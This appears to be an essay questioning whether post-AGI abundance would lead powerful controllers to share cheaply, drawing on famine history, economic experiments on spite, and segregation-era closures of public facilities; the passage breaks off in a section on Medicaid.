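# Ideological, punitive and paternalistic reasons for withholding or conditioning cheap benefits

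## The claim that abundance makes sharing cheap, and the controller it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay. Writers who take the prospect seriously often expect output to grow very fast, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think it plausible that growth rates would rise by several orders of magnitude. Such writers also often expect most of the new income to go to the owners of the machines, because employers would no longer need other people's labour. A small group might then hold most of the world's wealth and decide what everyone else receives.

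A common reply, the cheap-sharing argument, is that once wealth is vast enough, a small fraction of it can keep everybody in comfort, so a little kindness in a few powerful people is enough. This holds only if the controller, meaning the person, group or regime that decides who receives a benefit, has no reason other than selfishness to withhold it. Many past rulers had other reasons. Some withheld food or schooling they could easily have supplied because a doctrine forbade it, some because they hated the people in need, and some because they wanted those people to live differently.

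### The arithmetic of a small share

L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, supposes that American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. For that 1% to provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000, the billionaires' wealth would have to double sixteen times, increasing its power to buy what people need roughly 70,000-fold. This would take about 375 years at 3% annual growth, or eight years if the economy doubled every six months. The essay accepts that such giving would make everyone materially comfortable, provided that growth is that extreme and that the upheaval does not strip much of humanity of power along the way. L Rudolf L is gloomy about such a world for other reasons, expecting a frozen society in which the people who held capital at the start permanently keep their position.

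Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might "let even the poor live like kings". There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, or more than a hundred million stars for each billionaire. He was blunter in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), writing that "you'll be fine" even if oligarchs capture everything. He reasons that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, and that the worst case is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The tone is joking, but this is the strongest form of the argument because it requires only a few oligarchs to give away a small fraction of their wealth, however selfish the rest are.

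The argument's psychological premise is that wealth has diminishing returns. A second billion does less for its owner than the first, and at some point in the trillions the owner wouldn't notice another billion. An online summary of an earlier draft by Bostrom and his co-authors, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, includes "epsilon-magnanimity" among its goals. Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

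Present practice lends some support too. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled, the destitute and especially the old. They see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing. But those transfers are funded by taxes, and taxpayers in effect punish one another for evasion. Private generosity would need something else to sustain it. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which the owners of the robots value each other's cooperation and happen to make it conditional on a yearly transfer to everyone else. A shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

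For now, fear of revolt can give the powerful some reason to share their wealth, even if they aren't kind. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), American billionaires are drafting their own remedies for AI-driven inequality because they are anxious to defuse a populist revolt. That motive lasts only as long as a revolt could succeed. States have had a similar incentive since the industrial revolution, because they needed educated and reasonably prosperous workers to compete with other states. L Rudolf L expects AI that replaces labour to remove that incentive. If both incentives disappear, what the powerful give will depend on what they want for other people.

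### When a controller gives

A simple rule helps to sort the possibilities. A controller provides a benefit if

wB + s > c

Here B is what the benefit is worth to the recipients. The weight w is how much the controller cares about them, measured by the number of dollars he would give up for them to gain a dollar's worth of good. The term s is the value or disvalue he sees in providing the benefit, apart from anyone's welfare. It is positive if he believes that feeding the hungry is a sacred duty, and negative if he believes that the idle ought not to eat. Finally, c is everything he gives up by providing the benefit.

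Abundance lowers c but does not directly change w or s. As c approaches zero, the controller's decision depends on the sign of wB + s. If that sum is negative, the controller will withhold the benefit however cheap it becomes.

Suppose the benefit is a year of comfortable living, worth $50,000 to the recipient, and that automation cuts the cost of supplying it from about $50,000 today to $5. The weights below are invented, and the last column is for a later question about third parties.

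| Controller | w | s | wB + s | Provides at $50,000? | Provides at $5? | Would pay to stop others providing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No | Nothing |
| Slightly kind | 0.001 | 0 | $50 | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Punitive | −0.001 | 0 | −$50 | No | No | Up to $50 |
| Doctrinal | 0.001 | −$200 | −$150 | No | No | Up to $150 |
| Paternalist, recipient complies | 0.001 | $100 | $150 | No | Yes | Nothing |
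| Paternalist, recipient refuses | 0.001 | −$100 | −$50 | No | No | Up to $50 |

At today's price none of the five gives anything, so an observer could not tell how their characters differ. A billionaire's failure to support strangers in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what he would do when support costs him almost nothing. Reassuring guesses about his good nature call for the same caution.

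*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) is a well-known polemic about the purely indifferent controller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would by default destroy humanity, disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky calculates that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77. He has the money, but whether he sends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He would also run out of money before he had paid for three billion things at $77 each, and there are far more possible things than that. When w and s are both zero, having to give up anything at all is enough to prevent the gift.

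Several readers objected in the comments that the essay's human example supports the opposite conclusion. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to guess that so rich a man would spare a little for the less fortunate. The readers also cited the view of AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a superintelligence might care about people slightly. The dispute remains open for machines, which were Yudkowsky's subject, but the objection is a good one for human controllers, since few people have a w of exactly zero.

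Another reader in the same thread distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI that would pay one dollar for your survival would let you die if your air cost two. In the example above, w has to exceed c divided by B, which is one ten-thousandth. This threshold is low and falls further as provision gets cheaper. The term "indifferent controller" can cover anyone who gives other people's welfare no weight or a very small positive weight and doesn't object to their being provided for. The cheap-sharing argument is about this kind of controller, and it succeeds where w is even slightly above zero.

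A punitive controller wants certain people to be worse off, because he thinks they deserve it or because they belong to a group he dislikes. His w is negative, so a benefit worth ten times as much to the recipient bothers him ten times as much. Abundance tends to raise B as well as lower c, so it may make him more determined to withhold the benefit.

The doctrinal controller in the table cares about the recipients exactly as much as the slightly kind one does, but he has an ideological motive for withholding, meaning a reason that comes from a doctrine about how society should be. David Althaus and colleagues have written about the extreme form of this motive in their work on ideological fanaticism. A large enough benefit can outweigh the motive if s stays fixed. With s at −$200 and w at 0.001, he shares once the benefit is worth more than $205,000 to the recipient, so he might allow a cure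 for a fatal illness but refuse a monthly allowance. If his doctrine makes him object more strongly to more attractive benefits, however, a larger benefit won't overcome his objection.

The paternalist sets s according to what the recipient does. He wants to improve people by his own standards, against their choices if necessary, so he gives to those who behave, believe or live as he requires. People who meet his conditions may benefit greatly. But a woman who would have to abandon her faith or her way of life has to subtract that loss from the $50,000, and if she values the loss at $60,000, the offer is worth nothing to her. One of Yudkowsky's critics touched on the same difficulty with an example from Yudkowsky's fiction, an alien race that cares about humans but not in the way humans want.

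For a controller with an unlimited use for resources, c never becomes small in the first place, however much there is to go round.

Other people's opinions can also affect an owner's s. In the philanthropic equilibrium, each owner gives partly because the others would stop cooperating with him if he did not. This pressure raises his s, whatever he privately feels. The mechanism does not inherently favour generosity. If the owners cooperated only on condition that nobody supported some despised group, the same pressure would hold back an owner who was inclined to give.

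### Blocking

Someone who refuses to give may still let others do so. Blocking means preventing third parties, or the recipients themselves, from supplying what the controller withholds. If that costs an amount b, a controller blocks when

−(wB + s) > b

The left side is zero for the purely indifferent controller, so he never spends anything to keep out other people's charity. The punitive controller in the table would pay up to $50 a year per person to do so, and the doctrinal one up to $150, which is thirty times what it would cost him to supply the person himself.

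Some controllers object only to taking part themselves. A taxpayer may refuse on principle to fund a service without wanting to close it to people who pay for themselves. His s counts against giving but isn't part of the calculation for blocking. Whether a controller tolerates gifts from others is therefore one of the better clues to what he objects to.

Blocking matters most where there are many controllers. If fifty people hold the world's wealth and each independently has a one in ten chance of being kind enough to provide for everybody, the chance that at least one does so is above 99%. The cheap-sharing argument therefore doesn't need most of them to be kind. But if each also has a one in fifty chance of being a blocker, there is a 64% chance that the group contains at least one. These figures are made up, and a blocker can stop the others only if he has real power over them, which is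 a strong condition when they are as rich as he is. If he has that power, adding more kind donors does not help.

The same problem arises in a more hopeful scenario, in which Alexander imagines plutocrats who each rule a colony world as god-king and compete for subjects, probably by offering better material conditions. This competition would protect even people whose rulers felt no kindness towards them, as long as they could leave. A ruler who forbids subjects to leave is blocking.

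### Reading motives from the record

Rulers do not publish their values of w and s, so we have to infer from their conduct why they withheld something. Famines are useful cases for this because the benefit is obvious and cheap to supply. Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who thought famines so easy to prevent that he found it amazing they happen at all. Marcus argues that courts should prosecute officials who create famines. Two of the article's cases, Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33 and Ethiopia in 1983–85, show which facts bear on motive and how far each one can be trusted.

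An indifferent controller withholds only to save c, the cost of sharing, so withholding is better evidence of another motive when it uses up the controller's own resources. Soviet grain exports during the famine are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since the government wanted the proceeds for industrialization, and a ruler with no malice might have sold the grain for the same reason. The patrols that kept people out of the cities are harder to explain that way. In a single month of early 1933, the authorities intercepted 219,460 people who were trying to get there. This took men and effort and saved little food, although a planner might have wanted to keep workers on the farms for the next sowing.

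Offers of outside help are a sharper test because when foreigners pay, the material cost to the controller falls close to zero and a refusal needs some other reason. By Marcus's account, Stalin allowed no food imports or aid into the affected region despite pleas and offers, while starving peasants could see the state's emergency stores of grain and potatoes. But a regime may refuse aid out of pride or fear of what foreigners would see. Both motives belong under s, and neither requires ill will towards the hungry.

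Accepting aid and handing out food do not by themselves show a positive w. Ethiopia's military government, the Dergue, under Mengistu Haile Mariam, accepted foreign food and controlled where it went. The threat of air strikes kept relief convoys off the roads to rebel areas in the northern provinces of Tigray and Wollo. Soldiers used the distribution centres in government-held territory as bait, conscripting the young men who came and detaining other people for resettlement far away. Survivors told interviewers that they had not felt it was safe to go there. De Waal (2025), in *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation*, argues more generally that rations can form part of an operation to destroy a society. He cites tables published in 1944 by Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", which show that the German occupiers set rations by racial group and allotted Jews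 by far the least.

Bans on self-help are stronger evidence than any of this, because people who feed themselves need nothing from the controller. Soviet officials refused Ukrainian peasants permits to look for food in Russia, and border guards seized bread from those who had crossed anyway and were returning. Under a law against theft of socialist property, courts sentenced some 125,000 people in 1932–33, many for taking an ear of corn from a collective farm. In Ethiopia the armed forces bombed markets in rebel areas, and the government restricted trade and travel there.

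It also matters who went without, because neglect tends to follow poverty and weather. But the Ethiopian famine was worst in Tigray and Wollo, with a brief episode in Eritrea, and all three had separatist rebellions. Kenya went through the same drought with no famine. The evidence on Ukraine is more disputed than Marcus allows. He writes that hunger was largely unknown across the border in Russia, but famine also killed many people in Kazakhstan and along the Volga. His toll of five to eleven million Ukrainian dead relies on older work, including Robert Conquest's 1986 history, and is higher than most later estimates. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin was targeting Ukrainians as a nation.

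Warnings from colleagues inside a government rule out ignorance, and practical warnings can also show that a policy was failing by the controller's own standards. By August 1932 regional officials had written to Stalin that the grain quotas would bring famine. Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the Soviet government, had reported a real risk of famine himself, yet he answered that Bolsheviks could not put the needs of the state in second place. In Ethiopia the head of the relief commission, Dawit Wolde Giorgis, told Mengistu in 1984 that a terrible famine was coming. Mengistu told him not to let "petty human problems" consume him. That same year planners drafted a plan for ten more years of collectivized farming, and Giorgis later wrote that even they did not believe in it.

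Withholding food for strategic reasons can look like malice on every one of these tests. A government at war may bomb a market, turn back a convoy and single out a province without hatred or doctrine, because food strengthens its enemy. The Ethiopian foreign minister told an American diplomat that food was a major element in the strategy against the secessionists. Under the decision rule, such a government faces a high c because even a meal that is cheap to provide gives the rebels a substantial advantage. Material abundance does not reduce that part of c, but a controller whom nobody can challenge no longer faces it.

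In *The purposes of starvation*, Conley and de Waal (2019) distinguish nine objectives that mass starvation can serve. Six are means to a further gain: weakening a population to control it, taking territory, flushing people out, theft, extreme exploitation and provisioning an army. A controller with unlimited machines and no rivals would have little use for these. But it could still pursue the other three, which are extermination, punishment and "comprehensive societal transformation", even after all its practical needs were met.

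### Marcus's scale of intent

Marcus coined the word "faminogenic" for conduct that creates famine or helps to create it. He divides such conduct into four degrees by the government's state of mind, separately from its particular motives.

- Fourth degree, incapable: an incompetent or hopelessly corrupt government cannot respond to a drought or a price shock, though it may not want anyone to starve.
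- Third degree, indifferent: an authoritarian government that arguably has the means to respond turns a blind eye.
- Second degree, reckless: officials carry on with policies of their own after learning that those policies are causing mass starvation.
- First degree, deliberate: a government uses hunger to destroy a population that it finds troublesome.

Only those who act recklessly or deliberately count as criminals in this scheme. One regime can do both. Marcus classes the Dergue's farm policy as second degree (reckless) and its campaign in Tigray as first degree (deliberate).

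Abundance would do most for people under governments of the fourth degree, where the cost c exceeds the government's means. It should also help people under governments of the third degree, if those governments are at all kind. In past cases of the third degree, however, prevention was already cheap and indifferent rulers still did not act. Emperor Haile Selassie's government largely ignored the hunger that followed Ethiopia's droughts of the early 1970s, and a revolution that drew on the resulting anger overthrew him. Sen's best-known finding is that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning multiparty democracy, which he explains by noting that politicians who ignore hunger lose elections. On this account, pressure from voters has done more to keep people fed than the kindness of rulers. People most want to apply the cheap-sharing argument to cases where that pressure is absent.

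De Waal notes that political scientists have taken up the four degrees more readily than lawyers have, and he has used them himself. *Inflicted starvation* (2018), a London School of Economics account of a discussion with him, describes "famines of recklessness" as the most prominent kind today and gives Yemen under the Saudi and Emirati blockade as an example. If that is right, the typical modern case involves leaders who knew what their policy was doing and wanted something else more. It then matters what they wanted, because great wealth or unchallenged power might remove the need to starve people for a war aim or an export target, but would not remove a leader's wish to create a new kind of society.

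The scale does not separate those wants, because it is based on what officials knew and intended, not on their reasons. The article describes an activist sent to collect grain in Ukraine who is hard to place on it. He emptied old people's storage chests and stopped his ears to the children's crying. He believed that the peasants would one day be better off for it, and that he and the people who sent him knew better than the peasants how they should live.

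## What experiments show about paying to make others worse off

Officials who starve a province usually have several reasons, and historians have to estimate the mix. Experimenters can remove most of those reasons. They give strangers some money, let one person reduce another's at a known price, and make sure that he gains nothing by it. If he pays p dollars to destroy one dollar of hers, and cares about nothing in the situation except how well off she is, then the weight he puts on her welfare (the w of the decision rule) is below −p. If he pays p dollars to add one dollar to her earnings, w is above p. By varying p, experimenters can measure how many people harm others, and by how much, at each price.

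### Burning other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, seated 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four behind screens. Everyone placed bets over ten rounds. Two people in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, received extra money, and all four saw this on their screens. When the betting ended, these two had about £11 on average and the other two about £6. Each person could then pay to destroy the others' winnings. Depending on the session, destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p.

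In one experiment, 62.5% of participants paid to destroy other people's money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings. At a price of 25p, people still destroyed about £3.15 each, compared with about £5.60 at lower prices, although the two economists who ran the experiment had assumed that 25p would more or less stop them. The amount destroyed hardly changed between 2p and 10p, and the share of people who destroyed anything did not depend on price anywhere in the range. People with more money did not destroy noticeably less of other people's.

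If we take the measure literally, anyone who paid 25p to burn a pound of someone else's money had a w below −0.25, making them more than 250 times as hostile as the punitive controller in the earlier invented example. But the pattern of burning suggests that many people objected to gains they thought undeserved, rather than to any gain by a stranger. Those who had received no gifts burned almost a pound for every pound of gift money, but much less of the money won by betting. Some of the favoured players burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs, and one of them explained afterwards, "So I fried them first".

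Participants may have burned money because they thought the researchers wanted them to, a problem known as experimenter demand. Their only other option in the last stage of the game was to do nothing. Zizzo and Oswald used neutral wording and, in about half the original sessions, had someone explain aloud that nobody could gain by eliminating another person's winnings. Among people who heard this and appeared to understand the game, 58% still burned. Burning was also free for anyone who expected to lose everything, because no one's balance could end below zero. About 30% of the burners did finish below zero before their balances were raised to zero, but they had not burned significantly more than the rest.

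Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness as a motive and made it free to destroy a partner's money. Forty students at Tilburg University, in fixed anonymous pairs, earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, for no gain. The rating task took up most of the session, partly so that destroying money would not seem to be the point of the experiment. In the open version, the partner learned exactly what the student had done, and students destroyed something in 8.5% of their decisions. In the hidden version, each student also suffered a random loss of up to €1.60, which made it hard to tell malice from bad luck. Students in that version destroyed something in 39.4% of their decisions, and the rate showed no sign of falling over the rounds.

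Twenty pairs is a small sample. A price of zero also makes the motive harder to infer, because someone who is indifferent to their partner may destroy the money out of boredom. Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that some students may have been retaliating in advance. The difference between the two versions is more informative, because the students had the same power to harm in both. They held back in the open version largely because their partners could retaliate. A controller whom nobody can punish is in the same position as the students in the hidden version, although even those students left their partner's money alone in about 60% of decisions.

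### Punishing people for being generous

Economists have tended to think well of costly punishment because people who pay to fine freeloaders can keep a group cooperating. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) examined whom people punish, using the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group earned most if everyone contributed everything, but each individual earned most by contributing nothing. After seeing the contributions, members could pay one token to take three from another member. The same four people played ten rounds, and nobody learned who had fined them.

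Students in every city fined those who gave less than they did. In some cities they also fined people who had given as much or more, sometimes as heavily as they fined those who gave less. This antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. Groups cooperated less where it was common. Average contributions ranged from 90% of the tokens in the most cooperative city to 29% in the least.

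Revenge is part of the explanation. Across the whole sample, students fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, probably because they guessed that the big contributors had fined them. Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behaviour such as tax evasion. The students were similar in age and mostly middle-class, so age and class do not explain the differences between countries. A few dozen undergraduates per city cannot represent a nation, but the results varied so much that it is hard to believe humans have one fixed appetite for harming others that a game in Warwick or Tilburg could measure.

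### Groups made out of nothing

Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) tested how little it takes for people to treat others as an out-group, meaning people they see as outside their own community. The participants were Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15, with 64 in the first series of experiments and 48 in the second. The boys estimated numbers of dots or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each boy which group he was in, supposedly based on his answers but actually assigned at random. Each boy divided money between two other anonymous boys by picking one column from a printed grid.

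In one such grid, each boy chose how many points to give a boy in his own group and a boy in the other. The options ran from 19 and 25, through 13 each, to 7 and 1. A boy who wanted the most for his own side should have chosen 19 and 25, which also gave the largest total. Only a boy who cared about being ahead had a reason to move towards 7 and 1, which gave his own side 12 fewer points and the other side 24 fewer. The boys' choices leaned in that direction. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report in *Minimal Group Effect* that the boys favoured their own group even when this meant a smaller joint total.

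Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded that discrimination between groups doesn't require a real conflict of interest. More recent work suggests that discrimination may not even require groups. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, ran seven preregistered experiments with over 1,400 people and left out any mention of groups. Participants still divided money unequally, depending on whether a single stranger had the same dot estimate, choice of painting or coin flip result as they did. In the simpler tasks, they gave 43.1% more to a stranger who matched them. One of the researchers suggests, in the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), that noticing a difference triggers a conflict signal in the brain and some negative emotion. The participants were British volunteers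 recruited online. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, cautions that the result does not mean real group identities are unimportant.

Studies across countries find the same tendency, though its strength varies. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Spuntrup, 2025) found favouritism towards arbitrary in-groups in all twenty. The University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026) describes a 25-nation experiment in which people valued foreigners' outcomes more when they saw the foreigners' nation as similar to their own.

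Most of this evidence shows favouritism, which is milder than hostility. A person who gives 43% more to someone like himself may still put a positive weight on everybody's welfare, in which case he would provide for everybody if he had great abundance. The choices that widened a gap at the in-group's expense point to a negative weight on the out-group's welfare. But the boys made those choices with other boys' money, so they are weaker evidence than experiments in which people paid out of their own money to burn someone else's.

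### How giving and harming respond to price

Other economists have treated punishment as a good that people buy. Anderson and Putterman (2006), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, varied the price of fining other members in a game like the one Herrmann's team used. They reshuffled the groups so that nobody could profit later from disciplining a freeloader. People bought less punishment as the price rose. Carpenter (2007), in *The Demand for Punishment*, found the same, but the amount of punishment changed by a smaller proportion than the price.

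Giving follows a similar rule. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 students divide tokens that were worth different amounts to themselves and to an anonymous partner. Nearly half were selfish or close to it. About three in ten aimed at equal payoffs. With 60 tokens worth one cent each to either person, such a student passes 30, and the partner gets 30 cents. If each token is instead worth three cents to the partner, the student passes only 15, but the partner gets 45 cents. The remaining students kept the tokens when they were worth more to themselves and gave them away when they were worth more to the partner.

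Falling costs therefore increase both giving and harming. In an invented example, 60% of people have a w of 0.01, 10% have −0.01 and 30% have exactly zero. When it costs ten cents to add or remove a dollar of someone else's money, nobody does either. At a tenth of a cent, 60% give and 10% harm, and lowering the cost to a millionth of a cent changes neither share. Once both acts are nearly free, the outcome depends on how many people have a positive or negative w, how much power each group holds, and whether the harmers can undo what the givers do.

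The experiments do not establish those proportions. Zizzo and Oswald calculated that at most 34.5% of people would burn money if preferences were distributed as Andreoni and Miller's early results implied, but 62.5% did. Similar students looked much kinder in a game about giving than in a game about destroying, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate of how many people are malevolent, including a low one. Applying these demand curves to the cheap-sharing argument is also a long extrapolation, because laboratory prices vary by a factor of about ten, while the argument involves costs falling many thousandfold.

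### A survey on eternal punishment

Burning a student's winnings is a mild harm. Althaus and colleagues, who study ideological fanaticism, asked people about the most extreme harm they could think of. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the responses of the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency.

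Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One began "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it" and gave the purpose "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another began "If I could create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" and ended "I would". The third was that the world should have such a system. Because it is easy to agree with a single statement, the researchers added two conditions. A person also had to answer "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, and had to say that at least 1% of all people in the world (more than 80 million people) deserve such pain forever.

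In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all the conditions on the statement about hell, and 7–11% did on the statement about personally creating such a system. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figures were 19–25% and 16–23%. People who wanted hell created also scored somewhat higher on a measure of sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several items about imposing one's beliefs or defending one's group (0.26 to 0.37).

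Careless answering is a serious problem, since nearly two-thirds of the original sample failed the attention checks. In Pakistan only 13% passed. The combined criteria give some protection. Someone clicking at random would agree with a given statement about three times in seven and pick "Forever", one of eleven options, about one time in eleven, so roughly 4% of random clickers would qualify. The researchers also dropped people whose percentages for those deserving extremely happy lives and those deserving endless pain added up to more than 110, which would exclude anyone who pushed every slider to the top. They report that the combined rates were similar without the attention checks. But these measures would not exclude someone who reads "evil people", feels disgust and picks the harshest answer each time. The samples were also not representative. In one American panel 39% were atheists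 or agnostics, against about 14% in another that was closer to the national figure.

Althaus and his co-authors hope that most respondents would not act on their answers. They add that powerful AI could make acting on a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because the AI would ask its owner what they wanted and then do it. If so, the usual objection to survey evidence, that people often don't do what they say they would, might apply less to whoever controlled the AI.

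For cheap sharing, how many people a controller wants to see suffer matters as much as how cruelly. A controller who would torment 1% of humanity might still provide well for the other 99%. But a quarter of respondents said that at least 7% of people deserve such torment, and a doctrine that counts unbelievers or class enemies as evil could make that share much larger.

### From students to rulers

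Critics of such games usually object that the stakes are small, and Zizzo and Oswald concede that people might behave differently with more money at risk. But they cite experiments with larger sums in which people still turned down unfair offers at their own expense. For a controller with astronomical wealth, the cost of harming somebody would in any case be trivial, as it was for the students. The larger difference between the two cases is what the victim loses. A student who destroys £5 of a stranger's unexpected winnings knows that the stranger will still eat that evening. The same student might well refuse to take away food or medicine, however little it cost to do so.

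Governments also differ from students in that a ruler has rivals, laws and a reputation to consider, and people who reach high office are not a random sample of the population. Committees and ministries may strengthen their members' spite rather than restrain it. In large experiments with students, adolescents and representative samples of adults, Bauer and colleagues found in *Nastiness in Groups* that people were more willing to pay to harm others when they decided as part of a group than when they decided alone, apparently because each felt less responsible for the result.

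## Denying public benefits to disliked groups

In the money-burning experiments, some participants paid a few pence to destroy a stranger's money. In the American South of the 1950s and 1960s, some white officials closed public facilities that their own voters used, because courts had ordered them to admit Black people.

### Jackson's swimming pools

In 1962, Jackson, Mississippi, ran four public swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. A swim cost 10 or 20 cents, and the city boasted that nobody in the country charged less. That May, a federal judge ruled that three Black plaintiffs had a right to unsegregated use of the city's recreational facilities. The city eventually desegregated its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo, but it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, which belonged to the YMCA. Black residents sued, and the Supreme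 Court decided their case, *Palmer v. Thompson*, in 1971.

Money explains little of the decision to close the pools. Three of them cost about $30,000 a year to run and took in $18,300, so closing them saved at most $11,700 a year, and the city went on maintaining two of them while they stood empty. The mayor, Allen Thompson, and his parks director swore that mixed pools would be unsafe and would lose more money. Justice Byron White wrote in his dissent that this forecast assumed white residents would not pay 20 cents to swim beside Black neighbours, some would attack them, and the authorities could not prevent it. Even if the officials felt no hostility, their forecast depended on hostility among residents.

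Thompson's own remarks make it hard to believe that he felt none. In 1962 he told a newspaper that "we are not going to have any intermingling", and when the pools failed to open the next summer he blamed "minor water difficulty". Yet he was apparently willing to pay for Black residents to swim, as long as they stopped asking to swim with white people. That same month he said the city could not build a proposed $100,000 pool for them while there was a "threat of racial disturbances". The sum equals more than eight years of the old pools' losses.

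White residents lost three of their four pools, and the YMCA kept the fourth open for whites only. The YMCA also bought the pool in the Black neighbourhood, but Black residents boycotted it. The YMCA then sold the pool to Jackson State College, a mainly Black institution, for use by students and their guests.

The Supreme Court upheld Jackson's pool closures by five votes to four. Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the city had closed the pools to both races alike, and that a court can rarely determine a group of legislators' dominant motive. Judges who had dissented in the court below thought the city had taught its Black residents a lesson: "in Jackson, the price of protest is high". Anyone who sued over a segregated library now had to consider that everyone might lose the library. Eisenberg (1986) notes in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)* that Supreme Court decisions in 1976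 and 1977 undermined the ruling's doctrine that motive is irrelevant.

### Schools without Black pupils

Prince Edward County in rural Virginia closed its public schools for five years, starting in 1959, to avoid integrating them. According to the historian William Thomas, 1,700 Black children went without a formal education. White children could attend a new private academy, supported partly by public money. The state offered grants of $150 per child, the county added $100, and residents who donated to the academy got a credit on their property tax. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Integration's Victims When Virginia Slammed the School Doors Shut* reports that 1,450 white pupils had the use of the old public schools' books, supplies and buses. The county's spending on a second school system shows that saving money was not its only aim.

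Some white children lost their schooling too. The Historical Marker Database records that many white families could not afford the academy or saw no need for it. Black children had "training schools" in churches and homes, and in 1963 federal and private funds paid for free schools open to anyone. The county leased its buses to these schools, which had to paint over the words "Public Schools". So county leaders did not stop others from teaching Black children, but they refused to have Black and white children taught together, and for four years they accepted that many Black children would not be taught at all. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme unconstitutional in 1964.

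The lasting damage is hard to measure. Heaton (2008), in *Childhood Educational Disruption and Later Life Outcomes*, found that the county's Black children ended up with about one year less schooling than Black children in neighbouring counties, but were not substantially worse off later in income, health or imprisonment. One explanation Heaton gives is that many had found substitute schooling. The other, which does not excuse the county, is that an extra year of school brought Black people in southern Virginia little benefit at that time.

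Segregationists founded all-white private schools across the South. In *Southern Academies*, Graves Williamson and Withrow (2025) identified more than 650 in seven states, mostly where white hostility had been strongest and the Black share of the population largest. They compared people who were of school age when an academy opened in their birth county with older people from the same county, and with people of the same age from counties that had no academy yet. White children who were six when an academy opened were two percentage points less likely to finish high school, three points less likely to enter college and two points less likely to be in the labour force as adults. The academies had no measurable effect on Black children's education or employment.

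These figures cover all white children born in the county, including those who stayed in public schools, so the loss among academy pupils may have been larger. They don't prove that parents knowingly accepted this loss, since some academies advertised themselves as college preparatory schools and a parent in 1965 could not have known how the pupils would turn out. But parents did pay fees for something the state had offered free. Local revenue for public schools also fell by 8% after an academy opened, and falling enrolment explains only a small part of the variation in those losses between districts. Some voters may have become less willing to pay for schools that their own children no longer used.

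### Race and the size of the welfare state

Racial hostility may also affect how much a country spends on its poor. In *Why Doesn't the United States Have a European-Style Welfare State?* (2001), the economists Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote gave two reasons why Americans redistribute so much less than Europeans. They concluded that American political institutions had kept the poor weak, and that racial animosity made many voters unwilling to fund programmes whose recipients were disproportionately Black. Standard economic explanations, such as differences in pre-tax inequality or social mobility, did not fit the evidence. Racially divided countries tend to spend less on welfare, and American states with larger Black populations paid lower benefits, though such comparisons can't fully separate race from everything else in a country's history.

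In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Martin Gilens studied individual Americans' opinions. Most wanted the government to spend more on education, health care and the elderly, but disliked "welfare". Among white people, the belief that Black people are lazy was one of the best predictors of that dislike. News magazines encouraged readers to associate welfare with Black people, since the share of Black people among the poor in their photographs was about twice the real share.

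### States that refused Medicaid money

The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended it to adults earning up to 138% of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the whole cost of the extension at first and 90% later. On financial grounds, a state legislator who valued a dollar of care for poor residents at more than ten cents had reason to accept. Twenty-five states had declined the extension by October 2013.

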